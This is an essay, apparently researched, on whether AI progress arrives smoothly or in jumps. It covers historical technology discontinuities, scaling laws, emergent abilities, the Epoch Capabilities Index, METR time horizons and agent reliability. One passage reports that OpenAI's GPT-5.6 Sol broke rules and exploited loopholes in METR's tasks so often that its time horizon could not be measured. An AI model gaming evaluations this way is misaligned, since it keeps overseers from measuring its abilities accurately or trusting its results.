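Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic. Grace explains the 1919 flight as a threshold effect. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners.

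The missile of 1957 also had to meet a threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace thinks people could have predicted the jump, because rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes. A forecaster who watched only the overall record would still have been surprised.

Jumps were also more common on measures that weren't the main purpose of the technology. The 16 trends that the researchers classed as features of a product, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job contained a large jump. This fits Paul Christiano's claim that progress is smooth in whatever people are trying to improve, though six trends is a small sample. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective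 explosives?* similarly suggests that when people care about a measure, they search hard for improvements, and there are plenty of small ones to find.

Large jumps may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

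### Can these results be applied to AI?

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed to have advanced suddenly, and it says its sample is likely to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The true share for ordinary trends could be much lower.

The choice of trend can also make a large jump look small. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. If all ships followed that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

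The choice of measure matters just as much. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development included, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT (all in 2014 dollars). *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, however, nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much as conventional firebombing.

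Nuclear weapons are also weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than they might appear. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a reactor concerns the chain reaction.

A more basic difficulty is that a year of progress means very different things in slow and fast fields. Conventional explosives improved by about 20% in the century before 1945, so a single improvement of 20% would count as a large jump. For a measure of AI that doubles every year, a large jump would have to be about 10³⁰-fold. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one participant imagined a secret American AI project that cost about $1 trillion when leading projects cost about $100 million. Given how fast developers were then increasing their use of computing power, the project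 would have been slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted this as a discontinuity, but such a lead could matter enormously to the project's rivals.

### From a record to an effect on the world

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that the first version of a new technology usually has little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing. Some of the large jumps were similarly disappointing. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Korzekwa argues that this happens because the easiest way to reach a milestone is to sacrifice everything else, as the builders of long-range aeroplanes did when they gave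 up carrying capacity.

Technologies tend to improve quickly after a weak first version appears. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. A weak first version may therefore give people some warning, but not necessarily much time to prepare.

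Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before testing anything. He thinks a government that spent billions of dollars on AI might also produce a first version that was already dangerous or of great strategic value. He gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong.

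A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* objected that researchers can make almost anything look continuous if they dig through enough archives. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for other large groups and their decision-makers, such as whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan. If a few developers watch their AI systems improve steadily but reveal little about them, everyone else could likewise experience that progress as a jump.

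### Sempere's base rate

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably hadn't chosen them for their sudden advances. He judged that 19 had undergone a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample.

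Sempere then assumed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps. That leaves four technologies out of 50, which he rounded to about 10%. To estimate when such jumps happen, he measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. He counted from 1750 for older technologies and left out printing. The average was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at all. Together, these figures imply about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given technology over ten years.

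For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance that such a jump happens at some point and, if it does, a 2% chance each year. Together these give a chance of between 5% and 6% over ten years. He says he didn't make this adjustment in a principled way and might change it substantially with more thought.

Sempere's sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but his judgements are more subjective. He usually decided whether a technology had jumped by reading a Wikipedia article about it, without calculating the size of the jump from data. In *Added techprior database* (2020), he justifies a big discontinuity for aviation by calling the Wright brothers "more analytical and capable than any before them", which describes the inventors but doesn't measure how far flight advanced.

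In a reply, an AI Impacts researcher compared the two samples, which had eight technologies in common. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausible big discontinuities and one as a possible medium one, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. The researcher also noted that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump in at least one of them is likely even if jumps are rare. A sudden improvement in AI that diagnoses cancer, for example, would count as a jump in AI but would be much less worrying than one in AI that predicts geopolitics.

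### A technology that does its own research

Sempere noted that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research. AI Impacts addresses this possibility in its discussion of an intelligence explosion, arguing that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate events, so a forecaster needs specific evidence that AI will be an exception. This is a reasonable starting point, but the group hasn't counted past feedback loops the way it counted past jumps.

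A very fast intelligence explosion might not count as a jump on AI Impacts' measure. In Christiano's scenario, ten years of progress happen in one. If all of that progress arrived in a single release at the end of the year, AI Impacts would count it as a jump of nine years, because it subtracts the year that passed. That is below its threshold for even a moderate discontinuity.

The sharp changes in growth rate that Grace found are therefore a closer precedent than the ten large jumps. Some were bigger than the tenfold acceleration in Christiano's scenario. Superconducting temperatures rose about 14 times as fast after 1987, and the doubling time for the brightest light fell about twentyfold with the laser. But both measures were narrow, and people sped up progress on them by finding new materials and methods. To judge whether AI could speed up its own development, a forecaster needs evidence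 about how much AI research AI systems can do and how much that speeds up progress.

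## What measurements of AI models show

AI developers leave a much fuller record than the makers of most earlier technologies did, because they train models of many sizes and test them on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. Researchers have looked for jumps within families of models that differ mainly in size and among frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

### Prediction error and computing power

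A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its prediction error, or loss, is low if it gives a high probability to the tokens that come next. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) recounts that Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 described "scaling laws", under which loss falls smoothly as models get larger. Loss also falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training.

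Loss falls roughly as a power law in computing power, so multiplying computing power by a given factor always cuts the loss by about the same percentage. For example, if loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is computing power, each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the loss by about 11%.

Scaling laws relate loss to computing power, not to time. In the same example, a developer who suddenly used a hundred times as much computing power as anyone else would cut the loss by about 21%. That drop could be a discontinuity even though it followed the scaling law exactly.

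In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements of its models' loss on text they hadn't seen in training. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

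In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. In those three years, OpenAI made most of its progress in later stages of training and in the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worries that this pattern is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it, but OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

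### The dispute over sudden abilities

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't show when the model will learn to translate or solve a logic puzzle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models was not enough to predict such abilities. The textbook survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities.

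In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each step right. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the model's chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the fiftieth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
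|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 of 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 of 50 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 of 50 | 61% |

From the first row to the last, the number of correct steps rises by a tenth, while the number of perfect answers rises more than a hundredfold. On a test of 200 such problems, the weakest model would solve about one, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability. The effect is much smaller for short answers. With five steps, the same improvement would raise the share of perfect answers from 59% to 95%.

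Schaeffer and his two co-authors redrew many of the published graphs with continuous scores, which give credit for nearly correct answers, and found mostly smooth improvement. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the team behind BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had already seen jumps disappear when it gave partial credit. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer's group still accepted that some discontinuities could be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

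### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

Later experiments found some jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models repeatedly during their training, using two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and by the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a 25% chance scores 0.75, while one that gives the right option 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12.

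All three scores began to improve only once loss had fallen below a certain level, so continuous scoring didn't remove the jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the researchers then defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition doesn't depend on model size, but a forecaster would still have to find each threshold.

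*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. Training starts from random settings, and on some tasks models of the same size learn a skill either well or barely at all, depending on those settings. Larger models succeed more often. Suppose that 10% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones learn a skill. The average over many training runs then rises steadily with size, but a developer who trains one model of each size may see two failures followed by a sudden success. Even with continuous scores, the models that learn a skill well remain a distinct group from those that barely learn it.

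Training a large model many times is too expensive, so the researchers worked with toy models and with language models whose settings they partly reset. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* extended the work to ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Abilities appeared suddenly, at random points in training, when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task.

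These models are tiny compared with frontier models, so the experiments show that real jumps can occur in a neural network but not how common they are in the largest ones. The results are also compatible with Christiano's view, which is about the field as a whole, not single training runs.

### Why all-or-nothing scores matter in practice

A jump that comes entirely from the scoring can still matter a great deal to users. A program with 49 correct steps and one wrong one may not run at all. Someone breaking into a computer network may gain nothing until every step works. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score measures what people want, and a model that improves steadily can suddenly become much more useful. AI Impacts' example of the boats shows the same threshold effect.

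People could predict such a change if they knew how many steps a task required and how accurately models performed each one. Anyone who expected accuracy per step to rise from 0.95 to 0.99 could calculate that success on a 50-step task would rise from 8% to 61%. But for many important tasks nobody has this information.

OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year. According to Free Press Journal, after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another. OpenAI also reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity at losses below 0.8. Pachocki said it hadn't been obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more new abilities to appear at losses between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky,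 quoted by thezvi, went further and said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

An improvement that looks ordinary on a graph of loss could therefore give a developer an ability that governments aren't expecting and that its rivals won't have until they reach the same level.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To follow the frontier over several years, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on a single test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it uses 37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

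Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The two rates are similar and could reflect the same trend.

At a rate of 14 points a year, a single model would have to beat the previous record by more than 140 points to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. That is seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At half that rate, the model would have to beat the record by more than 70 points. No frontier release has come close to that, though a much smaller step could still change the balance of power between rivals.

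The choice of benchmarks can also affect whether a model looks like a jump. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Todd reports that outside estimates placed it on the existing trend in Epoch's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd suspects that Anthropic's version includes more programming and other multi-step work. A reader objected that the outside estimates were conversions of Anthropic's data, so the difference may come from the conversion rather than the choice of tests. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record alone could suggest a single step at Mythos, while Anthropic's unreleased models point to a lasting acceleration.

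### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains the method in three steps:

1. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each of many tasks, most of them in software engineering.
2. They test a model on the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed.
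3. They read off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is its 50% time horizon.

A model with a time horizon of two hours may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. METR also publishes 80% time horizons, which are much shorter.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% horizons for several leading models. The last column shows how quickly the horizon doubled between each model and the one above it.

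| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Fox also describes a doubling time of about seven months over the whole record and about three and a half months since reasoning models appeared in 2024. On a logarithmic chart, the points lie near a straight line that later gets steeper, with no single jump.

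The ECI suggests a similar pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, this horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability could look like a leap on METR's chart. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was in this range, so the chart may overstate the progress between them. The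 faster growth after o1 was above this range and needs another explanation.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether the apparent acceleration is real. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits eight curves to each measure. In the formulas for these curves, *y* is the score, *t* is time and the other letters are constants.

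| Curve | Form | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | Progress at a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible step and a new rate when reasoning models appear |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a bend | At most one change of rate, at a date chosen to fit the data |
| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slight acceleration |
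| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Growth in which the rate itself rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve to only the early data, measured how far its predictions were from later results, then added one more observation and repeated. Their main measure was the average size of the errors over the following six months. They reached the same broad conclusions with four ways of choosing the data, such as counting only record-setting models or using every major release from three leading companies.

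The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across the three measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise in performance, after which performance improved about two to three times as fast as before.

This is the clearest sign of a break in the frontier data, but the study doesn't prove there was a distinct step. On each measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. Within the same few months, developers also gave models more computing power for answering questions and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes.

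Results on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on that setting in recent training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the researchers could easily have missed a change.

The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have tried to improve their models in both. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in work that is harder to check.

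### Benchmarks that moved abruptly

Scores on some individual tests have risen far more suddenly than the ECI. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in an unfamiliar game without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies.

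Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same model scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard test removes that reasoning after every move, so the 37-point difference came from the setup. Users who find a better way to run an existing model may also see a sudden gain without a new release, which makes unused methods a form of overhang.

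The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but changes to a few problems can't account for most of the rise.

The statistical model behind Epoch's mathematics index explains how steady improvement can produce these abrupt scores. It gives every AI model an ability *θ* and every question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *a* measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. For a question with a difficulty of 0 and an *a* of 1, equal steps in ability have very unequal effects:

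| Ability | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

If most questions in a benchmark are about equally difficult, the overall score stays near zero while models improve, rises quickly once they can answer questions of that difficulty, and then flattens near 100%.

Combining benchmarks hides these rapid rises if they happen at different times. If twenty tests each went from 0% to 100% in a single release, one test each month, their average would rise steadily by five points a month. The ECI smooths individual jumps in a similar way, though it isn't a simple average. Easy tests stop affecting the top scores just as harder ones start to.

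If a model's scores jumped on all of an index's tests at once, the index would jump too. The fairly smooth ECI is therefore good evidence that no recent model has made a large jump across the whole range of tests, but weak evidence about any particular ability, including ones that could bring power. For instance, a model with a modest lead on the index might be the first that can break into well-defended computer systems.

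A smooth line also doesn't prove that ability rises evenly. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like the Celsius scale, where every degree is the same difference in temperature. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, and a large rise may reflect a small one. The best models may be improving at a constant rate, as the ECI suggests, but that result depends partly on how Epoch chose to build the scale. Comparisons that only require ranking, such as which of two models is better, are more reliable.

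### What saturated tests and METR's ceiling hide

Once models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show how much better the next model is. In the table above, a rise in ability from 4 to 8 would be as large as the rise from 0 to 4, but the score would only go from 98% to just under 100%, so a jump in ability would barely show. Researchers then switch to harder tests, on which early scores are near zero. These tests may hide steady progress until scores suddenly rise.

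METR has a similar problem with long tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. To find a model's limit, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, and Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every three and a half months. A model could therefore be many months ahead of the trend or behind it without METR being able to tell.

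Cheating by models makes these measurements more uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes in METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The difference is about four and a half doublings, or roughly 16 months of progress at the recent rate. METR said none of its figures for the model were robust.

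In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

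The time horizons also come from tasks that are simpler than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers this serious enough that the chart says almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. He cites METR's own list of differences from real work:

- A computer can score every task automatically, which leaves less room for judgement.
- The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
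- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a mistake severely.

These differences affect the level of the curve more clearly than its shape. If real work were always ten times as hard as METR's tasks, models would reach each milestone later, but their time horizons would double just as often.

Naam argues that the gap is growing. He compares the 80% time horizons that the ECI implies with records of AI agents' actual work at two companies. By his estimates, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the ECI implies figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this difference arises because METR times its tasks by paying skilled newcomers to do them, and an expert who knows a project well may finish up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference in speed leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

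In records from inside companies, the agents' success rate could rise slowly even if their ability rises fast, because employees choose which tasks to give them and may hand over harder ones as they improve. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 13% of tasks lasting four to eight hours in March and 35% in October.

Newer models have already overtaken some that these studies measured. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had Gemini Neon. thezvi also notes in *AI #196* that Epoch AI had begun to review benchmarks and that some common ones had severe problems. Researchers may therefore revise some earlier points on these curves as well as the latest ones.

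## Why early systems are impressive but unreliable

A model can set a record on METR's chart of 50% time horizons and still be too unreliable to leave unattended. Dependable performance usually comes after further improvements.

This delay supports the case for continuous progress, particularly Paul Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version of a system comes first. An AI that succeeds once in ten attempts is a worse version of one that always succeeds, and repeated tests can reveal its ability early.

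### Occasional success before dependable success

METR (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on six public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't always solve. On three of the tasks, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%. On two others, it rose from zero to 83% on one and 100% on the other. Neither model ever solved the sixth.

METR saw occasional success before near-constant success on only three of the five tasks where models improved. But it typically makes about eight attempts at each task, and a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all eight 43% of the time. Some apparent leaps from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding may only reflect too few attempts.

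### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple model of how success depends on the length of a task. He assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, where a minute means the amount of work a skilled person does in that time. A long task has many steps, and a failure at any step ruins the whole task. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *t* is the length of the task, then:

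chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If an agent's 50% horizon is *h*, the longest task it can complete with probability *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The table uses a 50% horizon of five hours. Its last two columns show how long after the 50% horizon each stricter horizon would reach five hours, if horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, or every three and a half months, as they have more recently.

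| Required success rate | Share of 50% horizon | Longest task | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 97 minutes | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 46 minutes | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4.4 minutes | 43 months | 21 months |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 26 seconds | 66 months | 33 months |

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much warning people might get. For success on a given task to rise from 10% to 90%, the 50% horizon must grow about 22-fold. That takes 31 months at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. Systems would still pass through the unreliable stage at the faster rate, but people would have less time to react.

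### The gap between 50% and 80%

Early measurements fitted Ord's model fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would give it an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but the measured figure was 15 minutes.

Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

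In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had added a second number, *k*, to the formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model, in which the risk of failure is constant. When *k* is below 1, the risk falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The human figure explains a result that had puzzled Ord. People succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks. They succeeded more than 20% of the time, and a *k* of 0.37 gives 22%.

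For Opus 4.5, a *k* of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes. It also shortens the 99% horizon from about four minutes under a constant rate to about 15 seconds, which makes very high reliability look much further away. Hamilton found that METR's own curve fitted the data slightly better than his, although its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

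Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from how METR fits its curves. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve fall more gently. To test the effect, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR also had few long tasks when it first measured Opus 4.5, with only 14 of eight hours or longer, compared with 31 in the expanded set that METR (2026) introduced in January.

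Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain News gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, while Naam puts it at 4 hours. Ord's original model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, so Mythos Preview seems to fit the model better than Opus 4.5 did. But the true 50% horizon could be much longer. If it were 33 hours and the 80% horizon were 3 hours 6 minutes, the gap between them would be proportionally as wide as for Opus 4.5.

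The 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes to at least three hours, which suggests that fairly dependable performance also improved, by a factor of about seven. METR changed both its tasks and its fitting method between the two measurements, so this factor is approximate. Neither measurement shows how close the models were to 99% reliability.

### Difficult tasks or bad luck

A falling failure rate might mean that agents recover from mistakes or settle into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that METR's curves can't show that agents do either, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

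Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. About 28% of attempts fail in the first hour. By the tenth hour, nearly all the remaining attempts are on the easier tasks, and only about 7% of those attempts fail during that hour. The average hourly risk falls even though the risk on each task stays the same.

Zhao looks instead at how often repeated attempts at the same task agree. He cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas in Zhao's model a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. For five leading models in METR's original data, Zhao's results suggest that the risk of failure doesn't fall during a task, but this depends on assumptions he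 can't test. In the expanded data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

A model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Zhao notes that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 50% success rate may therefore succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others.

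### Tests of reliability itself

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from average accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made software tools fail at random. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

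Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on general tasks. The agents' stated confidence became more accurate, and recent models broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased a request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

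These results don't necessarily contradict the rapid growth in time horizons. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, the researchers score the consistency of its outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. An agent whose success rate rises from 10% to 90% scores 0.64 both times, although users would find it far more dependable after the change. The researchers also tested each model with only one set of supporting software on each benchmark, and they call their choice of measures subjective.

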